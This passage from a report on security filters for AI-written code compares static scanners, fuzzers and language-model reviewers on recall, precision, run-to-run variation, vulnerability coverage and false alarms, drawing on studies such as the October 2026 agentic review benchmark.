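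Combining a scanner with a different method can catch more vulnerabilities. Hassler and colleagues also ran 13 fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for failures. By automatic matching, the scanners found 40 of the 112 bugs and the fuzzers found 43, with only 10 in common. The scanners' count falls to 12 when people read the warnings, while the fuzzers' count doesn't depend on interpreting a warning. But each fuzzer ran for 48 hours at a time on a complete program, so fuzzing this way isn't practical for checking a function that a model has just written.

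## How well language models do as the filter

A language model can also serve as the filter itself, which is a separate use from sorting scanner alerts or labeling test programs. It reads the code and anything else the filter supplies, such as the user's request or neighboring files, and writes a judgment without following a fixed list of rules. It can recognize the joined query in `find_items` even if nobody wrote a rule for that database library, and it can let the function pass if the user explains in the request that only a nightly script will call it. A scanner can't use the request, which is why Semgrep flagged BaxBench programs for a network setting that their instructions required.

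This flexibility makes a model reviewer harder to test. A scanner normally raises the same alerts each time it checks the same code, and a tester can trace each alert to a rule. A model's output is usually partly random, and a reviewing agent may also open different files each time, so two reviews of the same code can produce different verdicts. A reviewer can also give a wrong explanation for a correct verdict. For example, it might block `find_items` because the query has no time limit and miss the injection. Testers therefore need to score the explanation separately from the verdict.

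### Learning from a scanner's alerts

One early approach was to train a model to imitate scanners. *Transformer-based Vulnerability Detection in Code at EditTime* (Chan, Kharkar and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) describes a model meant to catch vulnerable code while a developer is still typing it, when it is too incomplete for many scanners. For training, the researchers labeled code as vulnerable if a scanner had flagged it. Their preferred version had a precision of 59% and a recall of 63%.

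A model trained this way learns to predict whether a scanner would raise an alert. It can do this on a fragment of code, and it may recognize close variants of a flaw that the scanner's rule is too narrow to match. But the training data labels any vulnerability the scanner missed as sound code, so the model learns to pass it. Suppose a scanner catches 40% of vulnerabilities and the model reproduces 63% of those catches. The model then catches about 25% of all vulnerabilities (0.40 × 0.63), plus any close variants it recognizes that the scanner missed. A recall of 63% against the scanner's labels would mostly measure how well the model imitates the scanner.

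Chan and colleagues also tried their detector on model-written code, using programming tasks that often lead to vulnerabilities, and reported up to 90% less vulnerable code. That figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of sound code the detector removed. They also deployed the detector in a code editor, but warnings from live use can't establish its recall. The 2023 results are a poor guide to today's model reviewers, which are mostly general-purpose models that work from written instructions.

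### GitHub's Copilot code review in early 2025

Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested the Copilot feature that comments on pull requests while it was in public preview. They used its default settings and didn't ask it to focus on security. They submitted seven sets of code with known vulnerabilities. Three were small test cases from NIST's collection, each with one weakness: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, or a cookie without a security setting. The other four were a deliberately insecure mobile app, web application and web service, and a version of Wireshark with many known flaws.

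On the first pass, Copilot reviewed 2,069 of the 2,119 files and made nine comments. Five were about spelling, and the other four, all on the mobile app, were about possible crashes and similar mistakes. None identified a known vulnerability. Copilot made no comments on the 878 Wireshark files it reviewed.

When Amro and Alalfi asked Copilot to review the web service a second time, it made seven comments after making none before, some about password fields and cleaning user input. Their repeat reviews used slightly altered code and a direct request for review, so chance may not explain the whole difference.

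The product built around the model caused part of the problem. The review feature skipped the mobile app's manifest, which lists the app's permissions, because it didn't support that type of file. Copilot's chat feature found vulnerabilities in the same file when the researchers asked it to review the code. The researchers also submitted a thousand files in one pull request, which is far from normal use. The study is good evidence that nobody should have relied on the preview for security in early 2025, but it doesn't show what GitHub's current checks catch.

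### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Models have since become much better at computer security, but many of the best-known results measure a different skill from the one a filter needs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a vulnerability in source code from building an exploit, the input or program that takes advantage of it. A filter mainly needs to find vulnerabilities, while an attacker also needs to exploit them.

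In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether the model was also ahead at finding vulnerabilities. Among 21 notable organizations, recorded high and critical vulnerabilities in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget.

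The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, reported more modest results. Several AI scanners had reportedly examined their code before Mythos Preview did. It found one new, low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Its precision was therefore 20%, although five reports take little time to check.

Skill at exploitation can still help a filter, because a reviewer that can build a working attack can confirm a suspected flaw before reporting it. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raised few false alarms overall. Like CodeShield's second tier, this confirmation step can remove false alarms but can't find additional vulnerabilities.

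### Current models on real vulnerable changes

In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that was still hard enough to distinguish between the best models. A suitable one appeared in October, when Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) published *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* They collected 265 real changes that introduced vulnerabilities into nine C, C++ and Rust projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. An agent received the change, its description and the whole repository, and had to report any security problems. The agent had no access to the project's later history or the web.

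To confirm that each change caused the vulnerability, the researchers usually ran an attack on three versions of the program. The attack had to fail before the change, succeed after it, and fail again after the later repair. Of the 265 cases, 217 passed automatic checks and people decided the other 48.

An agent got credit only if it explained the cause of the vulnerability. A warning about the right line with the wrong explanation counted as a miss. The results for the eight models were as follows:

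| Model | Recall | First finding correct | Minutes per review | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78% | 46–56% | 12.6 | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76% | 45–57% | 3.3 | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 75% | 50–58% | 20.8 | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74% | 47–55% | 1.4 | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 41–48% | 5.5 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 56% | 44–46% | 2.7 | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55% | 43–46% | 2.7 | $0.02 |
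| MiniMax M3 | 32% | 20–27% | 11.5 | $3.33 |

The second column of percentages contains ranges because the judge's notes don't always show which finding earned the credit. The differences among the top four are not statistically significant.

These figures are far higher than the scanners' results under a similarly strict standard. Hassler and colleagues read scanner warnings on known C bugs and found that CodeQL had identified 7% of the bugs. The two studies used different vulnerabilities, so the comparison is rough. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-6 sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 sol had missed in the same setup, and missed only four that the older model had found.

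Claude Opus 5.5 was used to judge the explanations and was also one of the eight language models tested, but this seems to have had little effect on the results. Its verdicts matched those of another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 96.9% of the nonempty reports, and changing the judge altered Opus 5.5's own result on only seven tasks.

The strict standard had a much larger effect. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. Average recall across the eight models was 63%, and giving credit for the right file would have raised it to about 88%. One nine-line change to curl left a request's path pointing into memory that the program later released. All eight agents reported something in that file, but four reported a memory leak and the three GPT models reported a logic error.

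The agents had more difficulty diagnosing vulnerabilities that involved more of the program. They found about seven in ten when the cause lay in one file, but fewer than four in ten when it spanned five or more files.

The software around the model also affected recall. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the reviewer more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code system raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but it cost about ten times the typical amount and produced more findings to read. A recall figure therefore applies only to the model and setup tested, and a team that changes either one needs a new test.

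### Blocking code for the wrong reason

Many filters return only a verdict, so a wrong explanation can go unnoticed. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In one case, a change let users supply the identifier of a past job, but the program never checked that the job belonged to the user's project. A reviewer blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how the page displayed secrets. A developer who fixed only that problem would have left the real vulnerability in place.

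They compared CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, with their own system, PRGuard, on 31 vulnerable changes. CodeRabbit blocked 24 but named the actual vulnerability in only 16. PRGuard, running on a DeepSeek model, blocked 22 and named 22. However, Chen and colleagues had chosen 12 of the 31 cases because an earlier run of PRGuard, on a different model, had discovered them. Their totals make it possible to separate the two groups:

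| Cases | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit named the flaw | PRGuard blocked | PRGuard named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 from project histories | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 that PRGuard had discovered | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

PRGuard and CodeRabbit identified the flaw equally often on the 19 cases that PRGuard hadn't helped to choose. PRGuard's whole advantage comes from the 12 it did help choose, so the study is weak evidence that it is the better reviewer. The study does show that a system can block an unsafe change for the wrong reason, since eight of CodeRabbit's 24 blocks were unrelated to the vulnerability.

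CodeRabbit named the flaw in 16 of the 24 cases where the changed files contained everything needed to establish it, and in none of the seven that required code from another file. CodeQL identified none of the vulnerabilities, although it had rules that applied to 21 of the 31 cases.

A filter can also identify a flaw correctly and still let the change through. On 37 changes that removed a security check, PRGuard named the flaw every time but blocked only 33 with the DeepSeek model and 26 with GPT-5.5. PRGuard blocks a change only if a second stage finds enough evidence in the code, and that stage sometimes rejected a correct diagnosis. A tester who looked only at verdicts would wrongly conclude that the model had missed these flaws, and so could overlook the better remedy of adjusting the rule for blocking.

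### How often model reviewers flag sound code

The test by Yang and colleagues doesn't measure precision because, as in the scanner tests on known vulnerabilities, a finding that doesn't match the known vulnerability may be another real flaw. They also ran the agents on repaired versions of the changes, and the judge never credited an agent with finding the original vulnerability. This doesn't mean the false positive rate was zero, because the judge credits only flaws that are present and so also rejects reports that wrongly claim the repaired flaw still exists.

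The number of findings is a little more informative. When an agent's only finding on the vulnerable version was correct, it reported nothing on the repaired version almost half the time, compared with about one time in six when that finding was wrong. The correct diagnoses therefore seem to have depended at least partly on the flaw itself. Most scanners' results did not show this dependence when Tang and colleagues gave them vulnerable and repaired C code.

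False alarm rates vary widely among the studies that measure them. PRGuard blocked five of 50 sound changes with GPT-5.5 and four with the DeepSeek model. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that leading general-purpose models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of sound code when judging single functions. The comparison involves a conflict of interest because the paper promotes a specialized model, for which it reports a rate of 9.7%.

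Giving a model more than a single function doesn't automatically prevent false alarms. *DREA* (2026) reports a test on pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. A model that received the whole file flagged 57% of the vulnerable versions and 41% of the repaired ones. It classified both versions correctly in 26% of pairs and incorrectly in about 10%, so it gave both the same verdict in the remaining 64%. A single agent that could explore the entire repository did worse. DREA's own method uses separate agents to explore and to judge. With GLM-4.7, an older model than the GLM 5.3 in the October test, this method had a false positive rate of 38%, compared with 43% when the model judged the function alone, and it also had higher recall.

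### Searching whole repositories

Some teams use a model to search all their existing code, which is a much larger job than checking a change. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, measured this with ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. They took 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months.

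Agents that received a whole project at once stopped early. GPT-5.6 Luna reported 65 bugs across all 20 projects, and its recall was 0.9%. Its recall rose to 7.6% when each session covered only a small group of files. The highest recall from any model was 20.8%, for GPT-5.6 Sol with a high reasoning setting, at a cost of $1,185.

Precision measured against the maintainers' fixes never exceeded 8.1% in these divided searches. But a panel of models that checked a sample of the findings judged about 85% of them to be real bugs, and a person who graded 180 of the findings mostly agreed. The agents were finding real bugs that the maintainers hadn't fixed, so a tester who counted every finding that didn't match a fix as a false alarm would have underestimated precision about tenfold.

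### Variation between runs

Paina and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times and Muse Spark 1.3 five times. Recall hardly changed between runs, with standard deviations of 0.5 percentage points for Luna and 0.7 for Muse Spark, but the findings varied a lot. On average, only 57% of the findings in one Luna run appeared in another, compared with 63% for Muse Spark.

A reviewer's catch rate on a single run doesn't show whether running it again would catch more vulnerabilities. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60 of 100 vulnerabilities per run, on average. The first catches the same 60 every time, so a second run adds nothing. The second has an independent 60% chance of catching each vulnerability on each run, so two runs would together catch 84 on average (100 × (1 − 0.4²)).

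Repeating Muse Spark's review caught some extra bugs, but most of the bugs it missed in one run were also missed in the others, at least among those in the answer key. Its average recall was 15.9%, and its five runs together found 26.7%. If each run had found bugs independently, with the same chance for every bug, the total would have been about 58%.

Repeatability also depends on how the system organizes the review. *Antaeus* (2026) describes a system that prepares information about a repository before a model looks for logic flaws in it. With Claude Opus 4.7, the system found 20 of 35 known vulnerabilities, compared with 13 for the best alternative tested. On average, each vulnerability it found at least once appeared in more than 85% of its runs. The figure was below 60% for agents that explored the code freely, though they raised fewer false alarms than Antaeus.

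Because of this variation, an output filter may pass vulnerable code one day and reject the same code another day. Yang and colleagues' recall figures are probably fair averages over 265 tasks, but they ran each agent only once per task, so we can't tell whether an agent that caught a particular vulnerability would catch it again.

### Whether a reviewer shares the author's blind spots

Teams often review code with the same model that wrote it, or with another from the same company. *The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that such a reviewer may overlook the mistakes its model family tends to make. This is plausible, since the two models may have learned from much of the same data, but the paper doesn't measure the effect.

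Models can recognize many of their own mistakes. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, had agents fill in missing parts of real C and C++ programs that had similar, insecure code elsewhere. They used a working attack to identify the vulnerable results, then asked each agent whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the specific vulnerability in 64% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 70% and GPT-6 Astra in 76%.

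The agents rarely mentioned a vulnerability before the researchers asked. Opus 5.5 had warned about the vulnerability in 12% of its vulnerable programs, and the other two never had. A separate review step can therefore catch many vulnerabilities even when the same model writes and reviews the code.

*Broken by Default* (2026) reports a similar result. It used a mathematical solver to prove that 89 pieces of model-written code were vulnerable, then returned each piece to the model that had written it. The models recognized 70 of them (79%) as vulnerable. However, the test included no secure code, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The study by Sun and colleagues is less affected by this problem because an agent had to name the right bug.

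Neither result shows whether a different model would have done better. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. The errors were general mistakes, not specifically vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 and models from two other developers reviewed the altered pieces in new sessions.

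Two reviews by the same model shared between 52% and 62% of their findings, while reviews by Opus and a model from another company shared between 37% and 46%. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Opus. The mixed pair may have found more because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because the models came from different companies. On the 29 pieces where both pairs had complete results, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant.

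On the code alone, Opus scored higher than any of the outside models, the opposite of what we would expect if it had a blind spot for its own work. But the sample was only ten pieces of code, and a program decided which errors each review had found, with nobody checking its decisions by hand. As Song points out, a proper test would vary the author and the reviewer independently. If Opus did worse than GPT on code by Opus, but better than GPT on code by GPT, that would be evidence of a blind spot.

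Models from different companies also miss many of the same vulnerabilities. Yang and colleagues tested eight models on 265 vulnerabilities, 23 of which no model found. If the models' misses had been independent and every vulnerability equally hard to find, the expected number missed by all eight would have been less than one. In the test by Paina and colleagues, other models had a 5% chance of finding a bug that GPT-5.6 Luna missed in all nine runs, and an 87% chance of finding one that it caught every time. Some flaws seem to be hard for all current models to find, and adding a reviewing model from another company offers little extra protection against them.

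## Which kinds of vulnerability are covered

A filter's recall is an average over all the vulnerabilities in the test, so it depends on how many of each kind the tester included. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two filters are tested on SQL injection and missing authorization, where a program never checks whether users are allowed to do what they ask. Test A contains 90 injection flaws and 10 missing authorization flaws, while Test B contains 30 injection flaws and 70 missing authorization flaws.

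| | Recall on injection | Recall on missing authorization | Overall recall, Test A | Overall recall, Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 80% | 10% | 73% | 31% |
| Filter 2 | 60% | 30% | 57% | 39% |

Filter 1 catches 72 injection flaws and one missing check in Test A, for a recall of 73%. In Test B, the same filter catches 24 injection flaws and seven missing checks, for a recall of 31%. The mix of vulnerabilities also determines which filter looks better, since Filter 1 scores higher in Test A and Filter 2 scores higher in Test B.

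A filter's overall recall is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each w is the share of vulnerable items that belong to one kind and each r is the filter's recall on that kind. A team can estimate the filter's recall on its own code by putting in the shares it expects there, but only if the tester publishes recall for each kind.

Measuring recall for each kind of vulnerability takes a lot of test code. The 1,080 programs that Firouzi and Ghafari labeled come from only 108 tasks, which target kinds on the CWE Top 25, MITRE's list of the most dangerous weaknesses. Each kind therefore has only a handful of tasks, and ten programs that one model wrote for the same task may all share the same flaw. In their breakdown by kind, CodeQL and Semgrep often missed the targeted weakness but reported others, so counting any flag on a vulnerable program as a catch would overstate recall on the targeted kind.

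### What it means to cover a CWE entry

Toolmakers often describe a tool's scope by the number of CWE entries it "covers". This can mean at least three things:

- The tool has a rule labeled with that entry.
- The rule correctly fires on at least one example.
- The rule catches most examples.

NIST's coverage measure requires at least one correct report, but a toolmaker's total may only mean that the rules exist. According to GitHub's *CodeQL CWE coverage*, every CodeQL security query is linked to at least one CWE entry. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.23.7 (2025-12-05)* (2025) lists 491 security queries covering 166 CWE entries in the default set, and an extended set that adds 135 queries and 35 entries. These totals don't measure how often CodeQL finds the vulnerabilities it looks for.

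To make such claims more precise, MITRE's *Coverage Claims Representation (CCR)* (2011) proposed a standard format in which a toolmaker would list every CWE entry its tool looked for and specify whether each rule matched the entry exactly or only in part. MITRE stressed the word "claim" because it did not check whether the tools found what their makers listed. It ended the related compatibility program in 2024.

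A scanner may have a rule for a vulnerability and still fail to detect it. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) reports results for eight scanners on the Juliet suite, apparently from the test by Esposito and colleagues described earlier. The scanners should have detected a total of 146 CWE entries, with some entries counted for more than one scanner, but they detected fewer than half. Two scanners detected every entry they should have, so a published list of CWE entries may be accurate for one tool and badly misleading for another.

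*PurpCode* contains less direct evidence of the same problem. To get examples of insecure Python code for training a safer coding model, its researchers gave another model descriptions of individual security rules and CWE entries and asked it to write programs that violated them. A check that relied on Amazon's scanner CodeGuru confirmed vulnerabilities in only 2,485 of the 19,284 programs (13%). The model probably failed to produce the intended flaw in many cases, and CodeGuru has no rule for some of the CWE entries. Even so, a tester shouldn't assume that a scanner will catch a flaw just because somebody wrote it to match a published description.

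CodeShield's coverage figure needs the same caution. Meta states that CodeShield offers "coverage for over 50" CWE entries, which most naturally means that it has rules for them. The MD5 example in Meta's tutorial shows that at least one rule fires. Meta's documentation doesn't give a recall figure for each CWE entry, so it doesn't show that CodeShield catches most flaws of every kind it covers.

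The total also combines eight programming languages, so CodeShield may not have Python rules for all 50 entries. Some flaws, such as the MD5 call, count under more than one entry. A list of the entries for each language would be more useful than the total because it would at least show a team which flaws the filter has no rules for.

### Most research tools target a few familiar kinds

*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026), the largest survey of the field, reviewed 246 static security analyzers described in research papers published through 2024. Together, the analyzers addressed 161 CWE entries, but the average analyzer addressed only 2.75.

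Fifty-two analyzers looked for exposure of sensitive information, the most common target. Forty-four looked for injection in general, and 40 for reading or writing outside a memory buffer. Few looked for insecure design or misconfiguration, although both appear in the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of security risks in web applications.

The average of 2.75 is weak evidence about commercial scanners, because many research tools exist to demonstrate one technique on one kind of flaw. CodeQL's default set covers more CWE entries than all 246 analyzers combined, although GitHub and the survey count them differently. The survey is better evidence of which kinds of flaw researchers have found ways to detect. Even that evidence is limited, because the survey relies on what each paper reports its analyzer can detect, and only 11.8% of the papers report finding an exploitable vulnerability.

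### Flaws that suit rules

Rules work best when the evidence of a flaw is in one place and looks much the same in every program, as with a call to a dangerous function. Python's `eval` runs text as code, so a rule can flag the function's name. `yaml.load` can be unsafe on untrusted files and has a safer alternative, `yaml.safe_load`, so a rule only has to distinguish the two names.

Weak hashing is similar, because programs usually select a hash function by name and a rule can flag the names of functions known to be weak, such as MD5 and SHA-1. For hard-coded secrets, a rule can look for fixed text assigned to a variable called `password`, or for text in the format of a particular company's access keys. All of these checks work on a code fragment, because they don't depend on what calls the function or where its input comes from.

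A match still doesn't prove that the code is vulnerable. In one example from *PurpCode*, the user asked for a function that hashes text with SHA-1 and adds a fixed prefix. CodeGuru flagged the result and CodeQL didn't, which *PurpCode* counts as a miss by CodeQL. CodeGuru correctly reported a weakness, but whether that weakness is a vulnerability depends on how the hash is used. SHA-1 would be a serious mistake in a digital signature, where an attacker could exploit two documents with the same hash, but it might do no harm in a function that only generates labels.

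For flaws of this type, a team can raise recall by writing more rules. *CASTLE* (2025), a paper about a benchmark for scanners and language models, cites work by Bennett in which standard scanners detected between 11.2% and 26.5% of vulnerabilities. Adding improved Semgrep rules raised the detection rate to 44.7%. Missing or weak rules therefore caused many of the original misses, but more than half of the vulnerabilities still went undetected.

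### Flaws that give a rule little to match

Missing authorization is hard to detect because the flaw is the absence of a check. Suppose a website uses the repaired version of `find_items` but takes the value of `user` from the web address instead of the login session. The parameterized query prevents SQL injection, but a customer can replace their own name in the address with someone else's and see that person's items. Every line does what it appears to do, but the program never checks whether the customer may view those items.

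A rule that requires such a check before every database query would also flag queries to a public product catalog. To avoid such false alarms, the tool needs information about which data is private and which function performs the check. According to Hermann and colleagues, many analyzers that deal with access control look for a check before the program reaches a sensitive resource. However, nearly all of the 246 analyzers have hard-coded checks, which makes it hard for a project to add its own policy.

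Flaws in business logic are harder still, because the code may contain no security feature. Suppose an online shop calculates a bill as `price * quantity` and accepts a quantity of −3, so that it owes the customer money. The multiplication is ordinary, and a negative quantity might be correct in a function that handles refunds. A rule to catch the flaw would need a description of how the shop is supposed to work, which a general-purpose scanner doesn't have.

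Other flaws depend on configuration. Many web frameworks have a debug mode that shows detailed error pages, which helps developers but can reveal internal information to attackers. If the program reads this setting from the server's environment, the same code can be safe on one server and unsafe on another, and a scanner that receives only the code cannot determine which case applies.

A flaw can also span several functions or files. One file might build the SQL query by joining strings and another might pass it to `db.execute`, so neither file contains the whole path from the user's input to the database. A data-flow tool has to follow the value through the function call, which takes more computation and more knowledge of the program. Of the 191 analyzers in the survey that track data, 53 do so only within a single procedure and ignore or approximate calls to other procedures. More capable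 tools can follow the call, but only if the filter receives both files.

A model reviewer has no list of rules showing which vulnerabilities it covers, so the tester has to measure its recall separately on each of these kinds.

### CodeGuru and CodeQL on the same code

*PurpCode* compares the coverage of two scanners, CodeGuru and CodeQL, on model-written code. The researchers ran both scanners on four models' answers to coding requests from CyberSecEval, Meta's collection of security tests for language models. The scanners' overall detection rates were similar for three of the models. For Claude Sonnet 4, for example, CodeGuru's rate was 5.9% and CodeQL's was 6.1%.

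The scanners reported different kinds of weakness. CodeGuru reported 11 of the weaknesses on MITRE's 2024 Top 25 list, while CodeQL reported only four. CodeQL most often reported CWE-563, with 26 alerts. This category covers values that a program assigns to a variable and never uses, which is often just untidy code. CodeGuru most often reported weak cryptography and command injection, where an attacker's input becomes part of an operating system command.

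*PurpCode* concludes that CodeGuru identifies more of the critical weaknesses, but the count of 11 against four is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The figures show which kinds of weakness each scanner reported, but not what share of the flaws it caught or how many reports were correct, because nobody had labeled all the programs. If the models never made a particular mistake, neither scanner could have correctly reported it. CodeQL's default set covers 166 CWE entries, so it has rules for more kinds of weakness than it reported here.

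Overlapping labels also raise the count. CodeGuru reported CWE-77, CWE-78 and CWE-88 46 times each, almost certainly because each command injection alert carried all three labels. CWE-77 and CWE-78 are both on the Top 25, so the same 46 alerts account for two of CodeGuru's 11 entries.

The two tools' methods may explain some of the remaining difference. *PurpCode* includes an example in which CodeGuru flags a call that passes a command to the system shell, whether or not the program shows where the command came from. CodeQL's injection rules generally look for a path from untrusted input, and a model's short answer may not include the input's source. In that case, CodeGuru would report more command injection than CodeQL on the same code. The extra reports would be correct if an attacker can supply the command, and false alarms otherwise.

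The researchers also had a stake in CodeGuru, since they used it to judge whether code was secure when training their own model and Amazon supported the work. Their result may still be right, but a team choosing between the scanners would need to test them on labeled examples of the flaws it cares about.

### What models get wrong outside benchmarks

To calculate recall for a realistic mix of flaws, a tester needs to know which flaws occur in code that people use. For *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 733 Python and JavaScript files whose developers said that a coding assistant, usually GitHub Copilot, had written all or part of them. They scanned each file with CodeQL and a second tool, then checked the alerts by hand.

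The files contained 628 weaknesses of 43 kinds. These were the most common:

| Kind of weakness | Number found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficiently random values (CWE-330) | 114 | 18% |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 62 | 10% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 60 | 10% |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 39 | 6% |
| Uncontrolled search path (CWE-427) | 35 | 6% |

Eight of the 43 kinds Fu and colleagues found were on MITRE's Top 25 for 2023, and they accounted for 233 of the 628 weaknesses (37%). A test limited to that list would leave out most of the weaknesses, including the most common kind. Firouzi and Ghafari's labels cover only weaknesses on the Top 25. The collection of vulnerable code in *PurpCode* covers 90 kinds, more than three times as many as the next broadest dataset it was compared with. But its mix differs from the other two, with resource leaks and command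 injection among the most common kinds.

It makes sense to concentrate on the Top 25 because MITRE intends its list to identify dangerous weaknesses, while the 628 include uninitialized variables and calls with the wrong number of arguments, which are often ordinary bugs. The severity of even the most common kind, predictable random numbers, depends on context. They are a serious problem in a password-reset link but usually harmless in a game, and games made up about 16% of the Python files. A tester therefore has to decide whether to weight each kind by how often it occurs or by how much damage it could do.

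The GitHub figures also leave out flaws that the scanners missed, because Fu and colleagues removed false alarms by hand but did not search for unreported vulnerabilities. Improper access control accounts for only 13 of the 628 weaknesses, but the real number may be much higher, since a scanner has little to match when a check is missing. Most of the code also dates from 2022 and 2023, and today's models may make different mistakes.

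### Python on one side, C on the other

The mix of flaws also depends on the programming language. In the JavaScript files, the most common weaknesses were code injection and cross-site scripting. In the Python files, they were weak random numbers and command injection. C programs have many memory errors that ordinary Python code rarely contains, because Python manages memory automatically.

Researchers mostly study code generation in Python and vulnerability detection in C or C++. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed papers published in 2025 at leading software engineering venues. Of the nine studies of generated code that they list, at least eight included Python and six used only Python. They also list 24 studies of vulnerability detection and related tasks, of which 18 used only C or C++ and two included Python. Research on rule-based tools also favors C and C++ over Python. Of the 246 analyzers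 that Hermann and colleagues surveyed, 99 can analyze C or C++ and six can analyze Python.

A detector's score on a C dataset such as PrimeVul is therefore weak evidence of whether it would catch the joined query in `find_items`. Comparisons between scanners and model reviewers have the same problem. Yang and colleagues, whose best models found more than 70% of vulnerabilities, tested them on C, C++ and Rust projects that people maintain, while the measurements of scanners on model-written code come mainly from Python. Some of the difference in recall may come from the kinds of flaw in each test. Finding out how much would require testing both methods on the same code and reporting results for each kind of flaw.

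## False alarms and alert fatigue

Researchers usually test filters on code with a high share of vulnerabilities, because otherwise they would need very large test sets. In everyday use that share is probably much lower, and so is the filter's precision. Somebody has to read the extra false alarms or do without the code the filter blocked.

### When vulnerable code is rare

In the test by Firouzi and Ghafari, where 39% of the programs were vulnerable, CodeQL had a recall of 34%, a false positive rate of about 11% and a precision of 67%. Suppose a filter with the same recall and false positive rate checks 10,000 outputs from a coding assistant, and 1% of them are vulnerable. The filter catches 34 of the 100 vulnerable outputs. It also flags about 1,060 of the 9,900 that are not vulnerable, so its precision is 34 / 1,094, or about 3%.

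The same calculation for other shares of vulnerable code, again per 10,000 outputs, gives these results:

| Vulnerable share | Vulnerabilities caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 1,326 | 653 | 67% |
| 10% | 340 | 964 | 26% |
| 1% | 34 | 1,060 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 1,070 | 0.3% |

These figures are illustrative, since the 1% share of vulnerable outputs is invented and CodeQL's rates may not carry over to other code. Its false positive rate would probably be lower on everyday outputs. Every task in the test targeted a dangerous weakness, so even the secure programs tended to contain database queries, file paths and other things for a rule to flag. If the false positive rate fell to 1%, the filter would raise 99 false alarms while catching 34 vulnerable outputs, a precision of 26%.

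A rearranged version of the precision formula shows what a filter needs when vulnerabilities are rare. With r for recall, f for the false positive rate and p for prevalence:

- Correct alerts per false alarm = (r / f) × (p / (1 − p))

In this test, CodeQL's recall is about 3.2 times its false positive rate. When 1% of outputs are vulnerable, there are 99 safe outputs for each vulnerable one, so the filter raises about 31 false alarms for each correct alert. To raise only one false alarm per correct alert, its recall would have to be 99 times its false positive rate. With a recall of 34%, that means a false positive rate of about 0.3%.

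Better recall helps much less. A filter that caught all 100 vulnerable outputs but still flagged 11% of the sound ones would have a precision of only 9%. Requiring both Semgrep and CodeQL to flag an output doesn't help much either. At the rates from the same test, the pair would catch 30 vulnerabilities and raise about 600 false alarms, for a precision of 5%.

A pass from such a filter is also weak evidence of safety. At CodeQL's rates, 66 of the 8,906 outputs that passed would be vulnerable, or 0.7%, compared with 1% before the check.

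### How developers respond

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers. Sixteen worked at a large company, and four were graduate students with industry experience. Most also ran a static analysis tool during the interview and explained aloud what they would do with the results.

All 20 participants thought such tools were worth using, but false positives and the way the tools presented warnings put them off. One said that a tool gave so many warnings that just looking at them made him think "ehhh forget this". All but one had struggled to understand a tool's results. Another participant couldn't tell from a warning why his code was bad or what he should have written instead.

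The interviews are good evidence about people's reasons, but they can't show how far precision must fall before people stop reading alerts. They were also about tools that mostly look for ordinary bugs, and they took place long before coding assistants became common.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) lists similar reasons why developers ignore a tool. It may not fit into their workflow, they may be unable to act on its warnings, or they may not trust its results. A bug it reports may also be possible in theory but never occur in practice, as with `find_items` when only the nightly script calls it.

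Google's engineers judge a warning by what the developer does about it. If a developer doesn't understand a report of a real fault and leaves the code alone, Google counts the report as an "effective false positive". A technically mistaken warning can still be useful if it leads someone to make confusing code clearer.

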